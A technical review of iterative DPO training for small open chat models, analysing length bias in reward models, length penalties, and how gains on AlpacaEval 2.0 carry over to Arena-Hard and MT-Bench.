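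Both correlations are weak, and even at 0.19, length accounts for less than 4% of the variation in reward. But iterative DPO trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, where a weak correlation has more effect. If rewards and lengths both follow a bell curve, the best of eight answers is on average about half a standard deviation longer than the worst at a correlation of 0.19, and about a sixth of a standard deviation longer at 0.06. With only two answers per prompt, as in Storm-7B's recipe, a correlation of 0.19 gives a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. So sampling more answers per prompt amplifies any length preference in the reward model.

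Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* that a bias toward longer answers compounds over rounds of DPO. DPO makes the longer winners more likely, so the next round starts from a model that writes longer answers. In the first set of pairs they generated, the winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers.

Best-of-n sampling also gives an idea of a reward model's length preference. The table compares the usual length of a model's AlpacaEval 2.0 answers with the length of the answers a reward model picked, using figures from Wu and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues.

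| Model writing the answers | Reward model choosing | Usual length | Length of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | PairRM, from 16 | 1,676 | 1,529 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO | PairRM, from 16 | 2,736 | 2,616 |
| SPPO on Mistral | PairRM, from 16 | 2,163 | 2,174 |
| Storm-7B | Starling-RM-34B, from 8 | 2,045 | 2,259 |
| Storm-7B | Starling-RM-34B, from 64 | 2,045 | 2,340 |

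Starling-RM-34B picks answers that are 10% to 14% longer than usual, as the mechanism predicts. PairRM doesn't, although Snorkel AI suspected that it favoured longer answers, and models trained with it did become wordier. One possible reason is that DPO learns from the contrast between the best and worst answers, and the table doesn't include the worst. If PairRM ranks very short answers last, the pairs still push the model towards longer ones.

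DPO by itself can also make answers longer. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a small open model, Pythia 2.8B, with a single round of DPO on two collections of human preferences. Preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens versus 75.7 in a set of dialogues and 37.9 versus 35.2 in a set of summaries. Yet the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of $\beta$, which let the model move further from the reference model, produced longer answers.

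To find out why, Park and colleagues examined the reward implied by the trained model, $\beta \log \rho(y)$ in the notation of the DPO loss. This reward had little or no relation to length for answers from the training data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance for answers the trained model wrote. A length bias that hardly shows in the training pairs can therefore be large on the model's own answers, which iterative DPO uses for the next round of training. Chen and colleagues rank answers by this implied reward, which may be why their chosen answers were so much longer than their rejected ones.

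Models also seem to learn length early in training. In the dialogue experiment, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of the first pass through the data. The model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at about the same time. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the problem arises because the DPO loss is inherently sensitive to length. It reports that a modified loss improved performance while making answers 10% to 40% shorter.

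Park and colleagues' own remedy is to subtract a penalty $\alpha|y|$ from the reward, where $|y|$ is the length of the answer in tokens, and then derive the DPO loss as before:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\big]$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.02, the value that Liu and colleagues used for Storm-7B, and the winner is 50 tokens longer than the loser. The new term then equals 1, so at the start of training the probability in the loss that the winner is preferred is already 73% instead of 50%. This cuts the pair's influence on the model by almost half, whereas a winner 50 tokens shorter than the loser would raise it by almost half. The model therefore learns most from pairs in which the shorter answer won. With this penalty, length barely rose in the dialogue experiment, and the win rate kept improving through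 two passes.

### A repeat of Snorkel's recipe

Wu and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO with Snorkel's starting model, prompts and reward model, and scored the model after each round. They did the same with SPPO and with identity preference optimization (IPO), which uses a squared loss to push the gap between the two answers towards a fixed target.

| Loss | Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
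|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | LC win rate, % | 17.1 | 23.8 | 24.2 | 22.3 |
| | Raw win rate, % | 14.7 | 20.4 | 24.5 | 23.4 |
| | Length | 1,676 | 1,723 | 2,028 | 2,189 |
| IPO | LC win rate, % | 17.1 | 23.8 | 21.1 | 20.1 |
| | Raw win rate, % | 14.7 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 22.5 |
| | Length | 1,676 | 1,693 | 2,660 | 2,760 |
| SPPO | LC win rate, % | 17.1 | 24.8 | 26.9 | 28.5 |
| | Raw win rate, % | 14.7 | 23.5 | 27.6 | 31.0 |
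| | Length | 1,676 | 1,855 | 2,019 | 2,163 |

Almost all of DPO's gain in length-controlled (LC) win rate came in round one, when it rose by 6.7 points and answers grew by only 3%. In round two, the raw win rate rose by 4 points, but answers grew by 18% and the LC win rate rose by only 0.4 points. This LC gain is well within the margin of error, as *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2025) reports standard errors of 0.7 to 0.8 points for LC scores on this test. Both scores fell in round three. IPO followed the same pattern, but with a larger increase in answer length. In its second round, the raw win rate rose by 2.6 points while the LC win rate fell by 2.7.

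Longer answers alone can't explain why DPO stalled. SPPO's answers were about as long as DPO's in rounds two and three, but its LC score kept rising and ended 6 points higher.

Wu and colleagues also compared all these models head to head using PairRM, which ranked each new round above the one before for every loss. In round three of DPO, the model therefore improved according to PairRM, the reward model that guided its training, while its LC score from GPT-4 fell. PairRM also ranked the final IPO model above the final SPPO model, although GPT-4 scored the IPO model more than 8 points lower on both measures. Wu and colleagues believe that IPO exploited a length bias in PairRM.

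A variant of SPPO shows how much raw win rates can depend on length. Wu and colleagues estimated each answer's chance of winning from either two or five sampled answers. After three rounds, answers averaged 1,961 characters in the two-sample version and 2,163 in the five-sample version. Their raw win rates were 28.2% and 31.0%, but their LC win rates were nearly the same, at 28.3% and 28.5%.

The DPO run ended 7 points below Snorkel's released model on raw win rate and 4 points below on LC win rate. Snorkel's answers are about 550 characters longer, which may account for much of the raw gap but not the LC gap. Wu and colleagues don't explain the LC gap. One possible cause is that they chose the training settings with the highest win rate according to PairRM, whose judgments had begun to diverge from GPT-4's. Snorkel may also have trained for longer or with a smaller $\beta$. Either could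 move a model further from its starting point, which would fit with the longer answers. The gap may also be partly due to chance, since there is only one run on each side.

Following the published recipe doesn't guarantee Snorkel's length-controlled gain of 9.3 points. A repeat run gained 5.2 points after three rounds and 7.1 at its best.

### A length penalty in the SFR recipe

Dong and colleagues noticed that their trained model wrote much longer answers than their starting model, so they repeated the training with a penalty. They applied it when ranking the answers and left the loss unchanged:

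$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - 0.001\,|y|$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of characters. An answer that is 1,000 characters longer than another loses one more point of reward. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the longer answer would need a 73% chance of being preferred before the penalty to have an even chance after it. In a third run, they replaced their own reward model with UltraRM-13B and used no penalty. The scores below are from the first version of their paper, and the lengths are averages over answers to Arena-Hard, probably in tokens.

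| Reward model | Length penalty | LC win rate, % | Arena-Hard, % | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | No | 37.2 | 29.1 | 656 |
| Their own | Yes | 41.9 | 22.1 | 382 |
| UltraRM-13B | No | 20.7 | 24.3 | 745 |

The penalty made answers 42% shorter and raised the LC win rate by 4.7 points. The final version of the paper gives lower LC scores, 31.3% without the penalty and 38.1% with it, a 6.8-point improvement. Dong and colleagues explain that the main model's 37.2% came from a different configuration of the GPT-4 judge, which they say agrees better with people. The choice of configuration therefore changed the main model's score by 6 points, about as much as the penalty did. With the configuration that gives 37.2%, the model's raw win rate is 45.4%, so length control lowers its score by 8 points, twice as much as for Snorkel's model.

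The length penalty lowered the Arena-Hard score by 7 points. Dong and colleagues think this reflects a bias towards verbosity in Arena-Hard, and they call for a length-controlled version. The UltraRM run partly supports this, since its model had the longest answers and the lowest LC win rate but still beat the penalized model on Arena-Hard. However, on Arena-Hard's technical problems, an answer that is 42% shorter may leave out steps that the user needs. Arena-Hard also can't reward length alone, because the main model beat the UltraRM model by almost 5 points with shorter answers.

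UltraRM-13B has a stronger length bias than Dong and colleagues' own reward model, but it is also worse at judging reasoning, so length alone doesn't explain the UltraRM run's low length-controlled score. Dong and colleagues add that this run reached a lower training loss, and suggest that UltraRM's preferences are more consistent and easier to learn. Park and colleagues' experiments suggest that a preference for length would be easy to learn.

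### Storm-7B with and without a penalty

Liu and colleagues compared penalized and unpenalized runs of three rounds each. The table shows the progress of the penalized run, which produced Storm-7B, and ends with the unpenalized run after its third round.

| Stage | LC win rate, % | Raw win rate, % | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7 | 12.4 | 1,376 |
| Round 1 (no penalty yet) | 29.4 | 30.5 | 2,058 |
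| Round 2, with penalty | 42.1 | 41.7 | 1,938 |
| Round 3, with penalty | 50.5 | 50.3 | 2,045 |
| Round 3, never penalized | 45.5 | 57.6 | about 5,600 |

Without the penalty, the raw win rate is 7 points higher and the LC win rate is 5 points lower, so anyone comparing only raw scores would choose the wordier model. The paper's text gives the unpenalized model's LC win rate as "12%", but its results table lists 45.5%, which is about 12 points below the raw win rate. The text evidently reports the gap instead of the score.

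Liu and colleagues describe the very long answers as full of meaningless repetition and overly complex reasoning. Their appendix includes an answer to why the moon is visible during the day, which gives a series of reasons, each under a heading, and wrongly states that the moon is always in the daytime sky.

Storm-7B's raw and LC scores are close partly because of when Liu and colleagues introduced the length penalty. They left it out of round one because answers from the top models on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard averaged about 2,000 characters, and they were content for their model to reach that length. The starting model wrote much shorter answers, and one round of training on answers from Nectar brought their length to 2,058 characters. The penalty then kept it there, close to the length of the baseline answers. This makes Storm-7B's LC score more trustworthy than most, but it also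 means the team tuned answer length to suit the test.

The unpenalized model's LC score is much less certain, because it is extrapolated from answers almost three times as long as the baseline's. The true difference between the two runs could be larger or smaller than 5 points.

Most of Storm-7B's improvement doesn't depend on the penalty, since the unpenalized run gained 27.8 points in LC win rate over the starting model, 85% of what the penalized run gained. The increase in length doesn't explain most of the improvement either, because rounds two and three added 21 points while answers stayed at about 2,000 characters. Liu and colleagues found that repeating the training on the round-one pairs brought no significant gain, so the later rounds needed new answers. The average reward that Starling-RM-34B gave the answers in the training pairs rose from −6.57 in round one to −5.28 in round two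 and −4.31 in round three.

### Choosing pairs of equal average length

Chen and colleagues tried to remove the length bias from the training pairs instead of penalizing length in the loss. Their method, DICE, starts with a model that has already had one round of DPO and uses no outside reward model. It samples 16 answers to each prompt and scores them with the model's implied reward minus a length penalty, $\beta \log \rho(y) - \alpha|y|$. It then searches for the value of $\alpha$ at which winners and losers have nearly the same average length. For Zephyr, an open chat model with seven billion parameters, this value was 0.023 per character, which changed the average length difference from 1,031 characters to −21. The next table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 scores after one round of training on pairs chosen with no penalty, with this penalty and with double this penalty.

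| Training of Zephyr | LC win rate, % | Raw win rate, % | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DICE | 12.7 | 10.7 | not given |
| No penalty | 13.3 | 15.4 | 2,570 |
| Balanced pairs ($\alpha = 0.023$) | 18.9 | 19.3 | 2,109 |
| Double penalty ($\alpha = 0.046$) | 14.4 | 9.1 | 876 |

Without a penalty, the raw win rate rose by almost 5 points but the LC win rate by less than one, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from length. Balanced pairs produced a model that scored higher on both measures with answers that were 18% shorter, even though the judge tends to favour long answers. A higher raw win rate with shorter answers is better evidence of improvement than a rise in the LC score alone, because it doesn't depend on the length-control regression. The double penalty made answers very short and lowered both scores, so brevity alone doesn't produce a high LC win rate.

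Chen and colleagues also tried Park and colleagues' penalty on the unbalanced pairs. At the stronger setting, answers averaged 2,030 characters, close to the length with balanced pairs, but the LC win rate was only 16.0%. In this experiment at least, choosing balanced pairs worked better than penalizing length in the loss.

### One round or several

Zhao and colleagues reached one of the highest LC scores of any small open model without iterative training. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to generate five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, ranked the answers with a reward model called ArmoRM, and trained the model for three passes on the best and worst ones. They never sampled new answers from the trained model, so the three passes count as one round. The resulting model has an LC win rate of 51.7%, slightly above Storm-7B's.

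RainbowPO combines several changes to the DPO loss. One of these, length normalization, divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens, so that long answers don't influence training more just because of their length. Without it, the LC win rate falls to 45.7% and the average length rises from 1,878 to 2,108 characters. The other main changes blend the reference model with a fixed target margin and weight each pair by how uncertain the reference model is about it.

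Wu and colleagues trained the Llama 3 version of SPPO from the same starting model and on the same prompts, so the two sets of results can be compared.

| Training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Reward model | LC win rate, % | Raw win rate, % | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22.9 | 22.6 | 1,899 |
| SPPO, one round | PairRM | 31.7 | 31.7 | 1,962 |
| SPPO, three rounds | PairRM | 38.8 | 39.9 | 2,066 |
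| DPO, one round, one pass | ArmoRM | 38.0 | 37.4 | 1,989 |
| DPO, one round, three passes | ArmoRM | 41.9 | 42.3 | 2,169 |
| RainbowPO, one round, three passes | ArmoRM | 51.7 | 47.9 | 1,878 |

One pass of ordinary DPO with ArmoRM does about as well as three rounds of SPPO with PairRM. Each SPPO round used a third of the prompts, so both models were trained on roughly the same number of pairs. ArmoRM has eight billion parameters, 20 times as many as PairRM, and was trained on about a million preference judgements. The comparison shows that a gain of this size doesn't require extra rounds, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model, because the losses and settings also differ.

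Zhao and colleagues chose many of their settings by looking at AlpacaEval 2.0 scores, so 51.7% is probably somewhat too high. When they replaced the GPT-4 judge with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, RainbowPO's lead over ordinary DPO with three passes shrank from 9.8 to 6.2 points.

Extra passes helped in Zhao and colleagues' runs, but not in Liu and colleagues' first round. One difference is that Zhao and colleagues' pairs came from the model they were training, whereas Liu and colleagues' came from other models. Chen and colleagues found that reusing pairs from other models can even make a model worse. When they trained Zephyr again on a sample of the UltraFeedback pairs used in its original training, its LC win rate rose slightly to 13.4% in the first round, then fell to 5.0% in the second.

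New samples don't guarantee steady progress. With DICE, Zephyr's LC win rate rose from 12.7% to 19.0% in the first round and 20.7% in the second, then fell to 14.0% in the third. A Llama 3 model rose from 18.2% to 25.1% and 27.6%, then fell to 20.6%. Chen and colleagues used the same prompts in every round and suggest that new ones might reduce the drop. But Wu and colleagues used new prompts for each round of DPO, and their LC score also fell in the third.

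Length bias in the pairs isn't the only reason for these declines. For comparison, Chen and colleagues had each chat model grade its own answers from 0 to 5. The winners and losers picked by these grades were balanced in length without a penalty, yet Zephyr's LC win rate still peaked after one round and Llama 3's after two.

*S-SPPO*, a 2026 follow-up to SPPO, points to another problem. The reward model often confidently prefers one of two answers that mean the same thing, which can destabilize training. The paper proposes treating such answers as ties and preserving variety in the model's answers. If a model's answers become more alike from round to round, more of its training pairs will have the same meaning, and the choice between them would then depend on small differences in wording, format or length.

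## Results on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench

Arena-Hard uses technical questions and MT-Bench uses two-turn conversations, so they test whether the gains on AlpacaEval 2.0 carry over to other prompts. The table gives scores for each starting model, a version with one round of training, and the final model. Wu and colleagues report the first two rows, Dong and colleagues the third, and Liu and colleagues the last two.

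| Model | Arena-Hard: start | One round | Final | MT-Bench: start | One round | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO | 12.6 | – | 20.7 | 7.51 | – | 7.58 |
| SPPO on Mistral | 12.6 | 18.7 | 23.3 | 7.51 | 7.21 | 7.59 |
| SFR-Iterative-DPO-LLaMA-3-8B-R | 5.6 | 22.4 | 29.1 | 7.69 | 8.17 | 8.46 |
| Storm-7B | 13.0 | 22.1 | 20.7 | 6.59 | 6.50 | 7.02 |
| Storm-7B recipe, no length penalty | 13.0 | 22.1 | 18.1 | 6.59 | 6.50 | 6.41 |

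On Arena-Hard, every final model beats its starting model by 5 to 24 points. MT-Bench scores change much less, and only the SFR model gains more than half a point.

### Storm-7B against GPT-4

Storm-7B matches GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a length-controlled (LC) win rate of 50.5%, and leads GPT-4-0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, by 20 points. On Arena-Hard, Storm-7B scores 20.7, far below GPT-4-0613's 37.9.

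The reversal is just as large against GPT-4-0314, whose answers are Arena-Hard's baseline. GPT-4-0314 has an LC win rate of 35.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, so by the Bradley–Terry formula Storm-7B should win about 65% of comparisons with it, but Storm-7B wins about 21% on Arena-Hard's prompts.

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 use the same version of GPT-4 Turbo as judge, so the judge model can't explain the difference in results. The prompts and baseline answers differ, and only Arena-Hard's judge first works out its own solution. In *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) read a sample of verdicts and found that GPT-4 Turbo marked answers down heavily for mistakes that led to a wrong result. An answer that reads well but contains such a mistake probably loses more often on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval 2.0, where many instructions have no single correct result.

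The choice of prompts can change how models rank even when the judge stays the same. Li and colleagues built two more tests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The model ranking from 250 prompts that passed Arena-Hard's quality filter had a correlation of 0.92 with Chatbot Arena's, compared with 0.46 for the ranking from 250 random prompts.

### How much of each gain carries over

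A ten-point gain on one test isn't equivalent to a ten-point gain on the other, because the baseline answers differ in strength. Odds are easier to compare because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, a stronger baseline divides every model's odds of winning by the same factor, so the ratio of a trained model's odds to its starting model's odds stays the same. For example, Snorkel's training raised the LC win rate from 17.1% to 26.4%, which multiplies the odds by 1.7, from 0.21 to 0.36. The next table applies this calculation to both tests.

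| Training | Odds multiplied by, AlpacaEval 2.0 (LC) | Odds multiplied by, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Snorkel, three rounds | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| SPPO on Mistral, three rounds | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| SFR, three rounds | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| Storm-7B, one round | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Storm-7B, three rounds | 4.7 | 1.7 |

The gains at equal length for Snorkel's model, SPPO, and one round of Storm-7B's recipe carry over fully to Arena-Hard. Storm-7B's next two rounds multiplied its odds of winning by another 2.4 on AlpacaEval 2.0 but slightly lowered them on Arena-Hard. More than half of its AlpacaEval gain, measured in log-odds, therefore comes from rounds that did not improve its Arena-Hard score.

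The SFR model gained more on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval 2.0. It beat the single-round version by 6.7 points on Arena-Hard and 0.29 on MT-Bench. This is the best evidence among these models that extra rounds can help on prompts outside AlpacaEval, but some of the 6.7 points may come from a difference in training data, because the single-round version used pairs from Nectar.

The prompts may also explain why gains from later rounds carried over for one team and not the other. Dong and colleagues included prompts from UltraInteract, a dataset of complex reasoning problems, and trained their reward model on extra mathematics and coding data. Storm-7B's prompts all came from Nectar, a general chat collection. Storm-7B's reward model seems a less likely cause, since Liu and colleagues picked Starling-RM-34B for its high rank on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models choose between answers.

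High scores on Arena-Hard can also be misleading. Dong and colleagues mention that they could score 35.7 on Arena-Hard, close to GPT-4-0613, and achieve an LC win rate of 44.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, but performance on academic benchmarks then dropped significantly. They released a lower-scoring model, which they had also checked by having people evaluate answers to some randomly chosen prompts.

### Which differences exceed the noise

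Li and colleagues publish a 95% confidence interval with each Arena-Hard score. They draw a new set of verdicts at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculate the scores. They do this 100 times and take the interval from the spread of the results. With so few draws, the ends of the interval are slightly uncertain. The interval for Snorkel's model was 18.5 to 22.2 in April 2024 and 18.9 to 22.9 that November, although the score stayed at 20.7.

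For models that score around 20, the margin of error is about plus or minus 2 points. If the errors of two models are independent, the difference between their scores has a margin of nearly 3 points. The true margin is somewhat smaller because both models answer the same prompts, but each prompt contributes two verdicts on the same pair of answers, and treating them as separate evidence makes the intervals too narrow. Three points is a reasonable threshold for distinguishing the models here, since their developers reported no intervals.

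| Comparison on Arena-Hard | Difference | Beyond 3 points? |
|---|---|---|
| Snorkel's model over its starting model | +8.1 | Yes |
| SFR model over its single-round version | +6.7 | Yes |
| SPPO on Mistral, round 3 over round 1 | +4.6 | Yes |
| SPPO on Mistral over Snorkel's model | +2.6 | No |
| Storm-7B over the run with no length penalty | +2.6 | No |
| Storm-7B over its single-round version | −1.4 | No |
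| Unpenalized Storm run over the single-round version | −4.0 | Yes |

Storm-7B's drop after the first round is too small to show that the later rounds hurt it. But a large improvement from those rounds is also unlikely, since the data are consistent with a gain of at most a point or two. Without the length penalty, the later rounds did lower the score.

Random variation in the judge contributes little to this error. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge the same GPT-3.5 answers three times, the scores were 23.05, 22.93 and 22.75. How a team runs the tested model can matter much more. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 41.1 in April 2024 and 46.6 in November, a difference of more than twice the margin in its interval. Its average answer length also changed, from 583 to 591 tokens, so the maintainers had evidently generated new answers. The intervals don't account for such changes, or for chance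 differences between training runs with the same recipe.

### Comparison with Meta's chat models

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat model of similar size, scores 20.6 on Arena-Hard. Snorkel's model and Storm-7B are about level with it at 20.7, and SPPO on Mistral is 2.7 points ahead of it, just inside the margin of error. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Storm-7B's LC win rate is more than twice that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

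Only the SFR model has a clear lead, at 8.5 points on Arena-Hard. This is also the fairest comparison, because both models were trained from the same base model, LLaMA-3-8B. On MT-Bench, the SFR model leads 8.46 to 8.16.

None of the small models comes close to Llama-3-70B-Instruct on Arena-Hard. The SFR model trails it by 3 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but by 12 on Arena-Hard, or by more than 17 if the November score is correct. Storm-7B leads it by 16 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but trails it by at least 20 on Arena-Hard.

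### Length and formatting on Arena-Hard

Arena-Hard's original score doesn't adjust for length or formatting, so a model can raise its score by writing in more detail. Li and colleagues measured this effect by changing only a model's instructions. When they told GPT-3.5 to explain things in as much detail as possible, its score rose from 23.2 to 29.9, a gain as large as the SFR model's over its single-round version. A similar instruction raised Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's score from 44.5 to 53.5, a larger gain than Snorkel got from three rounds of training.

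Length alone didn't have this effect. Telling GPT-3.5 to be "chatty" made its answers 10% longer but raised its score by less than a point. Li and colleagues suggest that the detailed answers may also have been more helpful.

In late 2024 Arena-Hard's maintainers added Chatbot Arena's style control. Under style control, telling Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write in detail lowered its score from 41.7 to 39.8. Ecosyste.ms' *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a software index's copy of the project documentation, lists scores from November 2024 with and without style control. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

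| Model | Average tokens | Original score | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 541 | 12.6 (10.9–14.0) | 15.2 (13.6–17.2) |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO | 564 | 20.7 (18.9–22.9) | 21.9 (20.3–23.8) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 585 | 20.6 (18.6–22.5) | 19.8 (18.2–21.7) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | 401 | 24.8 (22.9–27.1) | 34.9 (32.5–37.8) |
| GPT-4-0613 | 354 | 37.9 (35.1–40.3) | 49.7 (47.4–52.2) |
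| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 591 | 46.6 (44.3–49.2) | 44.5 (42.1–46.5) |

Longer answers explain little of Snorkel's improvement on Arena-Hard. Style control reduces its gain over its starting model only from 8.1 to 6.7 points, and the two models' intervals still don't overlap. One reason the reduction is so small is that Snorkel's answers are just 4% longer than its starting model's on this test, compared with 63% longer on AlpacaEval 2.0. Perhaps Arena-Hard's questions already call for long answers, which would leave less room for padding.

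Style control matters far more for comparisons with OpenAI's older models, which wrote shorter answers. Snorkel's model trails GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 by 4 points on the original score and by 13 with style control. The gap to GPT-4-0613 grows from 17 to 28 points.

The list has no style-controlled scores for Storm-7B, the SFR model or SPPO. Style control could change the SFR model's score substantially. Dong and colleagues observed that iterative training made its answers more detailed and better formatted, and they consider this a key factor in its higher win rates. When asked what gremolata is, the single-round version wrote one paragraph about the Italian garnish, while the iterative version added a numbered list of ingredients and a guide to proportions. Adding a length penalty to the same training recipe lowered the model's Arena-Hard score by 7 points.

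Removing the penalty didn't raise Storm-7B's Arena-Hard score, even though answers grew much longer on AlpacaEval 2.0. Extra detail seems to help on Arena-Hard up to a point, but the unpenalized run's repetitive answers were well past that point. It is therefore hard to attribute Storm-7B's low score to a bias against concise models. Its single-round version, whose answers were about as long on AlpacaEval 2.0, did no worse on Arena-Hard.

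### Why MT-Bench says little about these models

Snorkel's gain of 0.07 on MT-Bench is about 11 extra points across 160 grades, so a few different grades could erase it. If a model's average grade per question had a standard deviation of 2 points, its overall score would have a standard error of about 0.2, and differences below roughly half a point could easily be chance. By that rough standard, only the SFR model's gain of 0.77 over its starting model is clear. Its lead of 0.29 over the single-round version could be chance, though it is in the same direction as the Arena-Hard result.

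Li and colleagues compared the tests on all 190 pairs of 20 well-known models, counting a pair as separated if the two models' confidence intervals didn't overlap. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of the pairs, AlpacaEval 2.0's LC win rate 83.2%, and MT-Bench only 22.6%. MT-Bench's overall ranking still had a correlation of 0.90 with Chatbot Arena's. It can therefore put a varied group of models in roughly the right order while leaving most individual comparisons undecided.

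Strong models also score close together near the top of MT-Bench's ten-point scale. In Dong and colleagues' results, GPT-4-0613 scores 9.18, Claude 3 Opus 9.00 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 8.95. On Arena-Hard, the same three models score 37.9, 60.4 and 41.1. Claude 3 Opus thus leads GPT-4-0613 by 22.5 points on Arena-Hard but trails it by 0.18 on MT-Bench.

Another problem with Storm-7B's MT-Bench scores is that they come from a different judge, GPT-4 Turbo. It gave Liu and colleagues' starting model 6.59, while Dong and colleagues list the same model at 7.8. The change of judge probably accounts for most of this 1.2-point gap, which is larger than any training gain in the first table. In Liu and colleagues' own results, the final model scores 0.61 points higher than the unpenalized one, the only difference there large enough to take seriously.

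MT-Bench's separate scores for its two turns suggest a weakness that AlpacaEval 2.0 can't detect because it uses only single instructions. When Wu and colleagues repeated Snorkel's recipe with ordinary DPO, the MT-Bench score fell from 7.51 to 7.02 after one round and recovered only to 7.09 by the third.

| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and models trained from it | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
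| Starting model | 7.78 | 7.25 |
| DPO, round 1 | 7.45 | 6.58 |
| DPO, round 3 | 7.49 | 6.69 |
| SPPO, round 1 | 7.63 | 6.79 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 7.84 | 7.34 |
| Snorkel's released model | 7.83 | 7.33 |

Most of SPPO's drop on MT-Bench came in the second turn. Training on single-turn prompts might weaken second-turn answers, but Snorkel's released model was trained on the same prompts and shows no such drop. Wu and colleagues say they don't know why SPPO's score fell in the first two training rounds. Chance may have played a part, since each turn has only 80 questions. Neither SPPO nor Snorkel's model improved measurably on MT-Bench, although both roughly doubled their odds of winning on Arena-Hard.

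### The 2025 version of Arena-Hard

By November 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 92.0 on the original Arena-Hard, which left little room to measure further progress among the top models. The next version, Arena-Hard-v2.0, has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts, according to SourcePulse's project summary, *arena-hard-auto*. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 replace GPT-4 Turbo as judges. The writing prompts partly correct the original's lean toward technical problems, and using a Google judge makes the results less dependent on OpenAI's models. Because the prompts and judges differ, scores on the new version aren't comparable with the 2024 scores of the small DPO models.

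## Overlap between training prompts and test prompts

After its first round, Storm-7B kept improving on AlpacaEval 2.0 but not on Arena-Hard. A model trained on AlpacaEval's own prompts could show the same pattern. The effect such overlap can have on a score depends on what the training and test sets share and whether the prompts come with answers.

### What overlap can do

A training set may contain a test prompt itself, a paraphrase of it, or only prompts of the same kind. For example, one AlpacaEval prompt is "What are some toys I can buy my kids for imaginative play?" A question about which toys are good for pretend play would be a paraphrase, and a request for birthday present ideas would be of the same kind. Training on identical prompts or paraphrases gives a model an advantage on those particular questions. Training on prompts of the same kind is less clearly a fault, since a chat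 model should learn to handle what users ask, but it can make the test score a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

In ordinary fine-tuning, a training prompt that also appears in a test comes with an answer that the model can learn to reproduce. The main loop of iterative DPO provides no such answer, because the model writes all the candidates itself. The model learns which of them the reward model rates higher. If the same prompt appears in a test, the model is more likely to write that sort of answer, and it scores higher if the judge model also rates such answers higher. The effect on any single prompt may well be small. In the SPPO runs, for example, Wu and colleagues kept one pair per prompt and made one pass over the prompts in each round.

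Overlap is a greater risk when a model trains on ready-made pairs. Storm-7B's first round and the single-round version of the SFR model both used answers that other models had written to Nectar's prompts, so any AlpacaEval prompt left in Nectar would have come with answers.

The share of overlapping prompts also limits how much overlap can raise the win rate. If overlap affects only 1% of the test prompts, it can add at most one point to the raw win rate, even if the model goes from losing all those comparisons to winning them all. If it affects 20% of the prompts and raises the win rate on them by 20 points, it adds 4 points to the overall rate.

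### Where the prompts come from

AlpacaEval took its prompts from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project for testing training methods. AlpacaFarm had combined the test sets of five earlier projects. The UltraFeedback dataset also has several sources, which *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes. The counts below for its parts come from *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), and the sources of Nectar come from its public dataset card.

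| Prompt set | Used for | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, 805 prompts | Test | Self-Instruct (252), Open Assistant (188), Koala (156), Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues (129), Vicuna (80) |
| Arena-Hard, 500 | Test | Chatbot Arena |
| MT-Bench, 80 | Test | Written by hand |
| UltraFeedback, about 64,000 | Training Snorkel's model and SPPO | FLAN (20,939), ShareGPT (19,948), Evol-Instruct (10,000), UltraChat (9,929), FalseQA (2,339), TruthfulQA (811) |
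| Nectar | Training Storm-7B and the single-round SFR version | LMSYS-Chat-1M, ShareGPT, Anthropic's dialogues, UltraFeedback, Evol-Instruct, FLAN |
| Dong and colleagues' collection, 60,000 used | Training the SFR model | UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, OpenOrca, UltraInteract, Capybara, DIBT-10K |

Nectar has the closest links to the tests. Both Nectar and AlpacaEval include Anthropic's dialogues, although AlpacaEval used only their test portion. Nectar also includes prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations from the website that hosted Chatbot Arena, where Arena-Hard's prompts originated. UltraFeedback has no named source in common with the three tests, but about a third of it comes from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. Some people paste published test questions into chatbots, so such collections can contain them.

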